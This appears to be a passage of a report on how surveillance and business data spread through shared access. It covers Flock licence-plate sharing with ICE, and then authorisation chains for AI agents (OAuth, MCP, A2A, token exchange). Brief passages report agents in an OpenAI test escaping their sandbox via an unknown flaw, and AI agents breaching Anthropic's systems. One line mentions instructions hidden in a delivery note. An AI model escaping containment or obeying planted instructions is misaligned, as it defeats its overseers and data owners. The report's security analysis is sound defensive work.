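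On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches covering roughly the previous 24 hours and typed "ICE" as the reason. The sheriff's audit recorded that 89 networks had been searched but didn't name them. UWCHR found matching entries in the audits of at least ten other Washington agencies, including the police in Auburn, Renton and Wenatchee. It concludes that the search almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working law, which restricts police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. The audits don't record results, so they don't show whether ICE learned anything.

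A federal agent can get a Flock search without already knowing a deputy who will run it. UWCHR cites a local blog's report that HSI agents and others emailed police mailing lists in June 2025, asking someone to run a search. Officers from several departments in western Washington did so. If one department refuses, another list member with access to the same cameras can still run the search.

Partners can extend access further by running searches for agencies outside the sharing agreement. According to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*, California police illegally shared license plate data with agencies in other states, and those agencies then searched it on behalf of ICE. The California departments had chosen to share data with the out-of-state agencies, but not with ICE.

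Flock's later reforms dealt mainly with the first two routes. *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes three "gates" for federal access. A local agency must make itself visible to federal users, a federal agency must then request access, and the local agency must accept. None of these gates stops a local officer with a valid login from searching the cameras. 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found that thousands of agencies nationwide were still sharing cameras with Florida's wildlife police at the end of January 2026.

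The reason an officer typed for a search used to be the main clue, for the agency that owned the data, that the search was a favour for another agency. Flock emailed customers in January 2026 to say that their network audits would no longer include the reason, the officer's name or the plate number. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, a post on the activist site Have I Been Flocked, quotes the email. Flock now makes officers choose a standard offence category, and it automatically blocks immigration searches in California. An officer who wanted to run a search for ICE could probably choose another category.

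### Copies in regional and federal hubs

An agency can also send its plate records to a hub, which combines them with records from other agencies. The agency usually signs a memorandum of understanding first, and its cameras then send records to the hub continuously.

Many hubs belong to the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA) programme, a federal grant scheme created in the 1980s that the White House drug policy office oversees. Koebler (2026), in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data*, counts 33 regional HIDTA programmes, which together cover all 50 states. Koebler relies largely on documents that the activist Cris van Pelt obtained through public-records requests.

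Local, state and federal officers share intelligence in both HIDTA intelligence centres and fusion centres, so the two are easy to confuse. State and local bodies run the fusion centres, whereas HIDTA centres belong to the drug programme and have executive boards, usually made up of law enforcement officials and government lawyers. Koebler reports that this setup causes confusion about who controls the data.

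Federal staff can work in fusion centers, where they may gain access to records that police have shared, but their presence doesn't show that any particular record has reached them. Official documents do describe this kind of onward access for High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) centers.

In Georgia, a city must sign a memorandum promising to send its data to a HIDTA before it can operate plate readers on state rights of way, the land along state roads. Koebler's headline says cities are "forced" to hand over their data, which is fair for these cameras. Flock Safety's *Georgia DOT LPR Camera Sharing Process*, a guide for police customers, says the rule does not cover cameras elsewhere. A city could therefore avoid this requirement by keeping its cameras on its own streets, but it would lose coverage of state roads, which probably carry much of the traffic it wants to record.

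Once the records are on federal servers, other federal, state and local agencies can search them. Some records also go to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs its own National License Plate Reader Program. DEA's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National License Plate Reader Program* (2024) describes this arrangement. Local agencies send their records to a regional hub, which may be a High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA) program or a large police agency, under memoranda stating that the hub may share the data with the DEA. The DEA signs its own agreement with the hub, and by the end of 2024 it had agreements with more than 250 agencies and hubs. Officers from partner agencies can search the DEA's system through a web browser.

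A plate record can thus travel from a city to a HIDTA, then to the DEA, and then to a police officer in another state. Through the memorandum, the city agreed to let the HIDTA share the record with the DEA, but the city has no separate agreement with the DEA or with the officer who runs the search.

The DEA requires officers who search for a plate's recent movements to have reasonable suspicion of a link to crime, or to need the information for a traffic stop or a missing-person case. Officers searching on someone else's behalf must enter that person's name and agency, which Flock's reason box did not require. The DEA deletes records after 90 days, while Flock's default is 30, so the DEA could still hold a copy of a record for two months after a city using the default deletes it.

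The chain from city to hub to DEA is older than the current immigration campaign, though Koebler presents the hubs as a tool of the Trump administration. The DEA approved its assessment in December 2024, a month before President Trump returned to office, and the document updates one from 2019. Koebler's evidence of pressure on cities to join the chain covers "the last several years".

Owners know least about what happens on this route. Flock's network audit records searches made in Flock, so it would not list a search of a copy on a federal server. Outsiders have trouble finding out too. Stanley (2026), in *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a North Carolina sheriff's office that refused a records request because "all data is kept on the Federal Houston-HIDTA database." The DEA has argued in court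 that open-records laws do not cover HIDTA records. Nobody outside the programme seems to know how many cities contribute, and a federal agency's access to a hub does not show how often it searches there for immigration enforcement.

### Legal limits on onward sharing

California has one of the older laws against this kind of spread. Senate Bill 34 (SB 34), in force since 2016, bars public agencies from selling or sharing plate-reader data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025).

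Whom California police may share plate data with depends on how the law defines "public agency". In October 2023, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued guidance citing the law's definition, which covers the state, its cities and counties, and their agencies. On this reading, California police may not share plate data with federal agencies or with police in other states. The activist van Pelt notes in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* that the definition also seems to exclude tribal police and the police of private universities such as Stanford, both of which appear on Flock's lists of California agencies.

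A law like California's SB 34 can reach more agencies than a clause in a sharing agreement, which binds only the partner that signed it. SB 34 applies to every California agency that receives the data, however many times it has been shared. But it gives the state little power over a Texas agency that already has the data, which is presumably why the law is meant to keep the data from leaving California.

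Many departments ignored the law or misunderstood it. In 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and California branches of the ACLU found from public records that 71 agencies were sharing plate data outside the state. They sent each agency a letter demanding that it stop by 15 June, Government Technology reported. The groups, not a court, had concluded that the sharing was illegal, but Attorney General Bonta took the same view in guidance issued four months later. In January 2024, EFF and the ACLU wrote to him that dozens of agencies were still not complying.

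Federal agents also still got license plate data indirectly, by having local police search it for them. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reported that Southern California agencies, including the Los Angeles police and the sheriffs of San Diego and Orange counties, had broken the law more than 100 times in one month by running these searches.

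California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025, alleging that it shared Flock data with police in at least 26 other states. *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the case was still in court a year later. Official enforcement has been slow, and private lawsuits may become harder. *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* (King, 2026) reports that an appeal court added an "actual harm" requirement to SB 34, the state's plate-reader law, in a case against the plate-reader company Digital Recognition Network. The ACLU and EFF have asked the state's supreme court to review the ruling. If it stands, a driver who sues would have to show that the surveillance caused some concrete injury, which is difficult for someone who cannot find out who looked up their car.

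Other states restrict the purpose of a search as well as who may receive the data. Virginia allows plate-reader searches only in certain kinds of criminal investigation. Illinois requires out-of-state police to promise in writing that they won't use its data to enforce other states' laws on abortion or immigration. Flock built this promise into its software in January 2024, before officers elsewhere began the searches in Danville's log. In June 2025, after finding that some of these officers were giving forbidden reasons, the company began to block searches of Illinois cameras if the search contained certain words. UWCHR cites research suggesting that police regularly violate the laws of all three states.

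Washington had no law specific to plate readers when UWCHR published its study. Stanley describes a wave of state laws since then against sharing data with the federal government. The Gazette (2026) reports that a growing number of conservative lawmakers also want to curb plate readers.

### Who controls the settings

Flock has usually answered criticism by saying that each agency decides for itself whom to share with. "It is a local decision," Langley wrote in June 2025. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Local politicians answer to local voters, and it would be odd for a camera company to decide whether a Texas sheriff may help ICE. But an agency can make this decision only if it knows what its settings do and can trust that no one else will change them.

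Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, meant to let only California agencies approved by its police chief or a deputy search its cameras. About 75 had approval. In January 2026, the city announced that other agencies had also gained access. From August to November 2024, a nationwide setting had exposed its first camera to federal users, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an Air Force base in Virginia. A statewide setting had also opened 29 of its 30 cameras to unapproved California agencies until police switched it off on 5 January 2026.

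*Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (Mountain View Voice, 2026) found that more than 250 unapproved agencies had made roughly 600,000 searches of the city's data between December 2024 and December 2025, or about 1,500 a day. Most of the officers probably didn't have Mountain View in mind, because a statewide search covers every participating network at once. The number of searches therefore measures how exposed the data was, but is weak evidence of how much anyone learned from it.

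The City of Mountain View says in its *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) that Flock turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. The city also says that Flock kept no records from that period, so the company could not tell whether any plate information had reached the federal agencies.

In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety admits that some California networks were "inadvertently accessible" to police in other states during 2025. The company took "full accountability", but said gaps in its logs sometimes made it impossible to determine the cause. It also says that it does not share customer data without explicit permission. Van Pelt argues that these statements conflict, which seems right, because Flock cannot be sure that a customer gave permission if it cannot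 tell how the network was opened. The company says it now keeps a permanent log of every change to the sharing settings.

Mountain View's police were also partly at fault. The chief, Mike Canfield, told the Voice that the department's regular audits had concentrated on its own officers' searches. The department could have checked records of the outside searches from December 2024 onwards, but it looked more deeply only after the newspaper asked for them. Canfield said he couldn't explain why nobody had noticed sooner.

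The Voice also noticed that El Cajon was one of the agencies Mountain View *had* approved. El Cajon's police had searched Mountain View's cameras about 7,000 times in a little over a year, while the attorney general was accusing them of sharing their own data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. In Flock's system each agency shares only its own network, so El Cajon's access did not let its partners search Mountain View's cameras. They would have needed an El Cajon officer to run the search or send them the results. The released records left out the reasons for the searches, so they do not show whether this happened. Mountain View removed El Cajon's access on the day the newspaper asked about it, and switched off all its cameras a few days later.

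### The investigative case for sharing

Police have good reasons to want one another's data. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, many of them small, and a suspect can drive through several jurisdictions in an hour. Langley argues that without shared tools, investigators lose time in the cases where it matters most. Flock's examples include an operation by HSI and police in Taylor, Michigan, against a child sex trafficking ring, which led to seven arrests, and an investigation by the FBI and local police into a $12 million jewellery robbery in Denver.

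These examples come from Flock, and UWCHR notes that researchers disagree about how much plate readers help solve crimes. But plate readers probably help sometimes, and a city that refused every outside request would eventually obstruct a search for a kidnapped child.

The examples support answering particular requests more than they support giving thousands of agencies standing access. In the Michigan case, one department chose to work with one federal agency on a serious crime. Mountain View's chief said that the cameras had helped with burglaries and a kidnapping, but the city's own police ran those investigations and would still have had the cameras if nobody else could search them. Standing access is faster, which may be decisive when a suspect is on the move, but it gives the owner no chance to refuse an individual search.

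Lisa Femia, a lawyer at EFF, told the Voice that departments should share data with few partners because of the risk of side-door searches. Fewer officers could then run a search as a favour, though one neighbouring department on a police mailing list would still be enough to make such a search possible.

### Where AI comes in

Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, and AI software turns each picture into text that officers can search. The software records the plate, make and colour, and sometimes details such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a broken window. Officers could not check thousands of networks for one car in a single search without software to read the plates.

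A newer feature called FreeForm lets users search video by describing what they want in ordinary language. *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* gives the example of "camo hat, forest green sweater", which finds video of a person dressed that way. Features like this could widen a partner's access without anyone changing the sharing agreement. A city that agreed to let its neighbour look up plates may not have considered whether the neighbour should also be able to search for people by their clothes.

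Other tools analyse records in bulk. According to UWCHR, Flock's software can reportedly pick out vehicles that often appear near each other and list those that have visited several locations of interest. ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) describes a product from Motorola Solutions, a Flock competitor, that is meant to combine data from across an agency, including emergency calls and body-camera footage. Tools like these make pooled records more revealing, because records from 89 networks might show where a driver works and whom they visit, rather than just that the car passed one camera at a junction.

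In the cases above, AI read the plates but officers made the searches. Hotlists need much less human involvement because the system automatically compares every passing car with a list of wanted plates. EFF reported in June 2026 that one hotlist used by agencies across the country targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. It reaches Flock's cameras through the FBI's National Crime Information Center, whose lists also cover stolen cars and missing people. A department could therefore refuse every request from ICE and still have its cameras being used to find people ICE wants.

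## How AI agents acquire access through connected services

An AI agent has no access to anyone's data until somebody connects it to a tool and supplies a credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that can take actions as well as look things up. This figure does not show how many tools a typical company's agent can call, and some of those counted are probably duplicates or abandoned experiments.

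The police officers in the Flock cases all searched one company's system, but an agent's request may pass through several companies' systems, each with its own kind of credential. The credential at each step determines what the agent can reach and how much information the next service can get about who made the request.

### One request through five parties

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example now keeps its orders in a database that agents can reach through an MCP server. A planner at the supplier asks the supplier's assistant whether part of a late order could go by air. The assistant passes the question to the freight company's agent. That agent needs the weights and delivery dates, so it calls the manufacturer's MCP server, which queries the database.

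| Hop | Credential | What reaches the receiver about the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to the supplier's assistant | Her company login | Her name and role |
| Assistant to the freight company's agent | A token that the freight company issued to the supplier | The supplier's name, and hers only if the assistant mentions it |
| Freight company's agent to the MCP server | A token for that server | Anything from her full identity to nothing |
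| MCP server to the database | The server's own database account | Usually nothing |

The evidence of the planner's identity is already weak at the second hop. If the assistant writes "Maria in planning wants to know", the freight company's agent has her name, but only as text that anyone could have typed. By the last hop, the database's records may show thousands of queries from the MCP server's account and no sign that a supplier or a freight company was involved.

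Surapani and colleagues advise analysts to draw two graphs of a chain like this, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and where it can go. This is close to the take-grant model's distinction between explicit and implicit arrows. In this example, the manufacturer's order data flows back to the freight company's agent, and probably on to the planner, regardless of what the first graph shows.

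### Consent and scopes

The freight company's agent would normally get its token for the MCP server through OAuth. In OAuth, the program that wants access is the *client*, and the program that issues tokens is the *authorisation server*. The usual sequence, when a person is there to give consent, runs as follows:

1. The client calls the service without a token. The service refuses, and its reply tells the client where to find the authorisation server and which scopes it needs.
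2. The client opens a page from the authorisation server in the user's browser. The user logs in there, so the client never sees the password.
3. The page names the client, lists the scopes and asks the user to agree.
4. The authorisation server sends the client a one-time code, and the client swaps this for an access token. The server may add a *refresh token*, which the client can use later to get new access tokens without bothering the user.

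An OAuth scope is a short label, such as "orders:read", that can specify a particular set of resources but has no obvious way to specify what the access is for. A token with that scope lets a planner open an order to check a delivery, and it also lets a salesperson open the order to see what a competitor pays.

The user's consent also covers one client. If the planner agrees to let the assistant read orders, the consent page will name the assistant but not the freight company. She may not know that her question will go to the freight company, and the assistant may not have chosen that company yet.

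### Standing accounts and borrowed tokens

The simplest way to connect an agent is to give it its own account and a key that it uses for every request. The manufacturer might give the freight company's agent an account that can read all open orders. Such an account gives the agent *ambient authority*, which is standing access that a program can use for any request, no matter who makes it. If a trainee at the supplier asks about an order that only senior staff should see, the agent can look it up with the same rights it would use for the planner.

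The developer peteski22 (2025), in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, found that three official MCP servers were each set up to use a single built-in credential. The servers were for the monitoring software Grafana, the code-hosting site GitHub and the payments company Stripe. GitHub's server used a personal access token, so anything the server did would appear under the name of the person who created the token. peteski22 attributes this design to the lack of a standard for passing a user's identity to the service behind an MCP server, and to the extra work the alternatives required, rather than to carelessness. Three servers are a small sample, and the findings may be out of date after a year because this software changes quickly. But all three companies have enough engineers that a staff shortage probably doesn't explain the design.

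A standing account has the advantage of keeping the agent's actions separate from any employee's, and the manufacturer can close it without locking anyone else out.

In the second arrangement, the assistant uses the planner's own token. Her limits then apply to the assistant, so it cannot show her an order she could not open herself. This is impersonation, so the manufacturer's records show only the planner, even if the assistant forwards the token to the freight company's agent. The assistant also gets access to everything else the token covers, although it may need only one order.

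### Exchanging tokens at each hop

A third arrangement replaces the token at every hop. Jones and colleagues set out the procedure in the token exchange standard, RFC 8693. Before calling the MCP server, the freight company's agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server that the manufacturer trusts. The *subject token* represents the party the agent is acting for, here the planner, and the *actor token* represents the agent itself. The agent also specifies the service and scopes it is requesting. If both tokens are valid and the authorisation server's own rules allow the request, the server issues a new token for that service.

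A simplified version of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-login",
  "aud": "order-server",
  "sub": "planner-at-supplier",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-company-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "supplier-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Each line is a *claim*. The first two identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. "Sub" is the subject, the planner, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. "Act" is the actor claim. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, the freight company's agent, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the supplier's assistant. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

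If the agent sends no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. A subject token can also carry a "may_act" claim that names who is allowed to act for the subject. The supplier's login system could use this claim to name the assistant as the only agent allowed to act for the planner, and an authorisation server that honoured the claim would reject the freight company's agent.

The new token can be much narrower than the old one. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts one minute. But Jones and colleagues let whoever runs the authorisation server decide what the token contains, so the standard doesn't require the scope to shrink at each hop.

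Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, which are nested in the token, are "informational only". Suppose the supplier's assistant is an earlier actor, and the manufacturer distrusts it because it has leaked data before. The order server can see the assistant's name in the token but may not refuse the request because of the past leak.

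This makes some sense, because only the current actor is using the token, and the list of earlier actors is only as reliable as the servers that compiled it. The manufacturer could also have objected earlier, if the assistant had to request a token from the manufacturer's authorisation server as the current actor. In a chain that crosses three companies, the assistant may never have done so. The nested claims are therefore more useful for reconstructing what happened than for preventing it.

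### Suppliers that hold tokens for many customers

The fourth arrangement is common in business software and predates AI agents. A customer clicks through a consent page once, and the supplier stores the resulting tokens so its product can keep working with the customer's data for months or years. Because the supplier does this for every customer, its token store gives access to many other companies' systems.

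Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams owned by Salesloft, used tokens to connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export data from numerous Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's analysts put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. Salesloft later said the intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

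The affected customers had not granted any new access that month. The intruder used the access each had previously given Drift. Salesforce's software received valid tokens from what looked like a connected product. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with stolen tokens "appear legitimate" to the service and recommends short-lived access tokens. These help less if the thief also has the refresh token and whatever secret the client uses with it.

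Google judged that the intruder was mainly looking for passwords and keys in the exported data. Customers had pasted secrets into support requests, so permission to read support records had become a possible route into other systems. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the support records that the intruder had copied. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

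Any product that stored tokens the way Drift's chatbot did would have carried the same risk, whether or not it used AI. But AI products need access to a lot of data to be useful, so their suppliers will tend to hold a lot of tokens.

The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is harder to assess because the two sides disagree about it. According to eSecurity Planet, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that model weights, source code and conversations were not exposed. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which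 covers outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

If Cathedral's account of the route is right, Anthropic was exposed through software it did not write, however well it guarded its models. The case is weaker evidence than Drift about stored tokens, because third-party software can let an intruder in without storing any. It was also a test by security researchers, whereas the Drift intruder was a thief.

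### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol's current authorisation rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. They make authorisation optional, so a developer can publish a server that lets anyone in and still comply. Servers that run on the user's machine should take their credentials from their environment, which in practice often means a long-lived key in a settings file. The OAuth rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web.

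For those servers, the strictest rules concern where a token may be used. A client must specify which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for another service. The server must not forward the client's token to any service it calls. To call another company's service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

These rules stop a carelessly built or hostile MCP server from using the freight company's token elsewhere. They also prevent the order server from passing on the planner's identity unless the manufacturer's developers build a way to do so, such as token exchange. Otherwise, the server queries the database through its own account, and the database cannot apply limits specific to her. peteski22 saw the ban on forwarding as one reason developers fell back on standing credentials. That seems to explain what developers did, although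 forwarding tokens would have been worse.

The specification's rules for scopes let access build up. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but when a server refuses a request because a scope is missing, the client should ask for a new token that covers the missing scope and every scope it had requested before. If the freight company's agent reads orders in the morning and has to add a delivery note in the afternoon, its afternoon token will cover both, even if it never reads another order. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this as a help to agents on long tasks, and it does spare users repeated consent pages.

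Tabata also explains that one client may use several MCP servers, each relying on a different company's authorisation server. The July revision requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a reply, when the reply identifies it, and reinforces the rule that credentials from one authorisation server must not be used with another. Tabata notes that these are established OAuth practices. They reduce the chance that a client will confuse one company's tokens with another's, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to give the freight company access.

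### What Agent2Agent requires

The supplier's assistant would more naturally connect to the freight company's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A) than through MCP. A2A is a protocol that agents use to give each other work, and it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, its address and the kinds of credential it accepts. The publisher can sign the card. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The supplier must decide separately whether to do business with the company that signed it.

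The A2A protocol requires the receiving agent to check every request about a task against what the caller may see. The agent's operator chooses how to determine what that is. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, an open-source project that makes identity software for agents, reviews the protocol's text and finds that the hardest questions were left open on purpose.

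If the freight company's agent needs to do something it isn't authorized to do, such as changing the delivery address on an order, it can pause the task and explain what it needs. The supplier's assistant can then pause its own task and ask the planner for approval. She sees the specific action and knows what she originally asked for, so she is in a much better position to judge than someone who reads a consent page in advance.

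However, the question goes back towards the person who started the task, who may not own the resource. The planner, for example, works for the supplier, but the order belongs to the manufacturer. Her approval should not be enough to change the order, and A2A leaves it to the companies to enforce that.

A2A also doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. It does prohibit treating a credential obtained during a pause as covering later messages on the same task, unless the companies or the issuer have expressly provided for that. Ghumare adds that the credential should go straight to the agent that needs it. If it travelled in the messages between agents, every agent along the way could read it.

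More fundamentally, an A2A request has no field for the operation the caller wants. The assistant sends a message, often in ordinary language, and the freight company's agent works out what to do. An MCP tool call includes a tool name that access-control software can look up in its rules, but an A2A request has no such name to check. The first firm check may therefore come at the manufacturer's MCP server, after the freight company's agent has read the request and decided what to do.

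AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain access by claiming to have it. Nobody has registered such an extension. AGNTCY also wants approvals to produce a token that is tied to a single task and expires when the task ends, but its own software does not issue these yet. The project has an obvious interest in finding gaps that its products could fill, but Zhou and Zhang independently support its main point. They describe MCP and A2A as standardising endpoint authentication and only coarse scopes.

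AGNTCY is less convincing when it cites an OpenAI security test as evidence for tying authority to tasks. The agents in that test exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Narrower tokens might have limited what the agents could do after escaping, but a system for recording grants cannot stop an agent from using a flaw to gain access that nobody granted.

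### When no one organisation governs every agent

If the supplier owned every agent and server in the chain, it could solve most of these problems simply by choosing one token format, running one authorisation server and switching off any agent that misbehaved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government from the research organisation Gradient Institute, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance their agents share.

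Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as when the supplier's purchasing agent talks to its warehouse agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The manufacturer, supplier and freight company might join a logistics platform that requires token exchange and a common set of scopes. Each could require the others to follow the rules but could not inspect or shut down their agents. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, as when the freight company's agent finds a customs broker's agent online and asks it questions.

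The available controls change from tier to tier. A company acting alone can replace a standing account with narrower tokens in an afternoon. On a shared platform, it must persuade the other members, some of whom may benefit from looser access. The freight company, for instance, might want to see all of the manufacturer's open orders to help it set prices. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls are progressively less within the deploying organisation's power and depend more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

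The tiers are an analytical scheme drawn from existing research, and they do not measure how often anything goes wrong. The order example fits them awkwardly. The manufacturer has an agreement with the supplier, and the supplier has one with the freight company, so each pair looks federated. But no agreement binds the manufacturer and the freight company, so the relationship that matters most to the manufacturer is closer to the open tier.

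Reid and colleagues also leave out failures in which a person breaks rules the organisations have agreed on. This keeps their subject manageable, but it excludes cases where an employee tells an agent to fetch something for a friend at another firm, which is the AI equivalent of the helpful deputy.

### Carrying identity between organisations

Several groups are trying to keep identity and authorisation intact as they pass from one company to another. Most of this work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its proposals begin as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless their authors renew them. An expired draft has not necessarily been abandoned, as a new version may follow.

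The most immediate problem is registration. The manufacturer's authorisation server has to recognise the freight company's agent as a client before the agent can request anything from it. Traditionally, somebody registers the client by hand and exchanges a secret, and AGNTCY notes that this has to be done for each agent with each partner. A company with ten agents and thirty partners would have 300 registrations to manage.

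Under a draft called Client ID Metadata Documents, the client instead identifies itself with a web address that its owner controls, and the authorisation server fetches the client's details and public keys from there. The July version of MCP recommends this method and deprecates an older form of automatic registration. The method lets the manufacturer tell that a request comes from a client under the freight company's domain, but doesn't help it decide what that client should be allowed to do.

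Another draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), is about the user. It describes how an application can get a token for another company's service through an identity provider, the system that handles an organisation's logins, if that service already trusts the provider for single sign-on. This would suit the supplier's assistant if the supplier's staff already log in to the manufacturer's systems with their own company accounts. It would not help the freight company's agent unless the manufacturer also trusted a suitable identity provider at the freight company. In May 2026 the draft, which the IETF's OAuth working group had adopted, was on its fifth version, numbered 04, which was due to expire on 22 November.

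*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster et al., 2026) covers access that passes through several companies. A client exchanges its token at its own authorisation server for a signed statement, then presents the statement to the next company's authorisation server and receives a token there. It repeats this at each further boundary. This looks like the most mature of the drafts, having reached version 14 in June 2026, and it expires on 4 December. The authorisation servers on either side of each boundary must already trust each other, so the method can only implement in software a business relationship that already exists.

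Two further drafts deal with the actor claims. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the list of actors across several exchanges. Two authorisation servers could both follow the standard even if one kept the supplier's assistant in the list and the other dropped it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the claim across different kinds of token. Both drafts were early individual proposals in mid-2026, at their second and first versions respectively.

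Prasad and colleagues define six versions of the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. Companies have reasons to hide their intermediaries. The supplier, for example, may not want the manufacturer to learn which freight companies it uses, or that it has handed its planning to an outside contractor. But the main reason for having the list is to let an owner see who has access to its data, and an owner that sees only part of the chain cannot tell who has access through the rest.

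Other groups have mostly left authorisation to OAuth. IETF slides from July 2026 for a possible working group on agent protocols assign authorisation to the OAuth group and agent identity to the WIMSE group. Charter text posted to the OAuth group's mailing list includes agents that act across several organisations. The Model Context Protocol has its own group on agents, and its *Agents Charter* acknowledges that delegation between systems run by agents currently depends on "ad hoc conventions".

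NIST and the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains a widely used login standard, have so far contributed mainly papers rather than specifications. In a paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards with AI agents. According to South's paper, which the OpenID Foundation published, current methods work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation but much less well when those agents delegate to others outside it.

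People working on these standards disagree about how much is missing from them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out to apply or extend existing standards without defining new protocols. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. The July draft is informational, so it would not bind anyone even if the IETF published it. Tabata also thinks companies can mostly use the OAuth practices they already have. Prasad and colleagues, like AGNTCY, see gaps that need new formats.

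The first view is probably right about identifying an agent, since the existing methods need wider use more than replacement. It is harder to defend for long chains of agents. Under current standards, a manufacturer can receive a correctly signed token listing every agent the request passed through, but have no agreed way to learn what each company in the chain had permitted the next to do.

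## When an agent uses its access for the wrong party

A valid token shows the manufacturer's order server that the freight company's agent may read orders, but not why the agent is requesting a particular one. The agent might be helping the supplier's planner or a competitor's employee, or it might be following an instruction that somebody hid in a delivery note. Computer scientists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed, and their standard example is a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

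### Hardy's compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into a form a computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy calls the account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output.

Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. Its engineers had the compiler write these statistics to a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX, so they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also contained BILL, the file that held the billing information.

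Things then went wrong in four steps:

1. A customer found out the name of BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so it opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

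In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the licence Tymshare had given it and the rights of the customer who ran it. Its programmers wanted it to use the licence to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious checks. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could check for BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

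A narrower licence, covering only STAT, would have protected the billing records. But a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone proposing a fix that STAT needs protection too.

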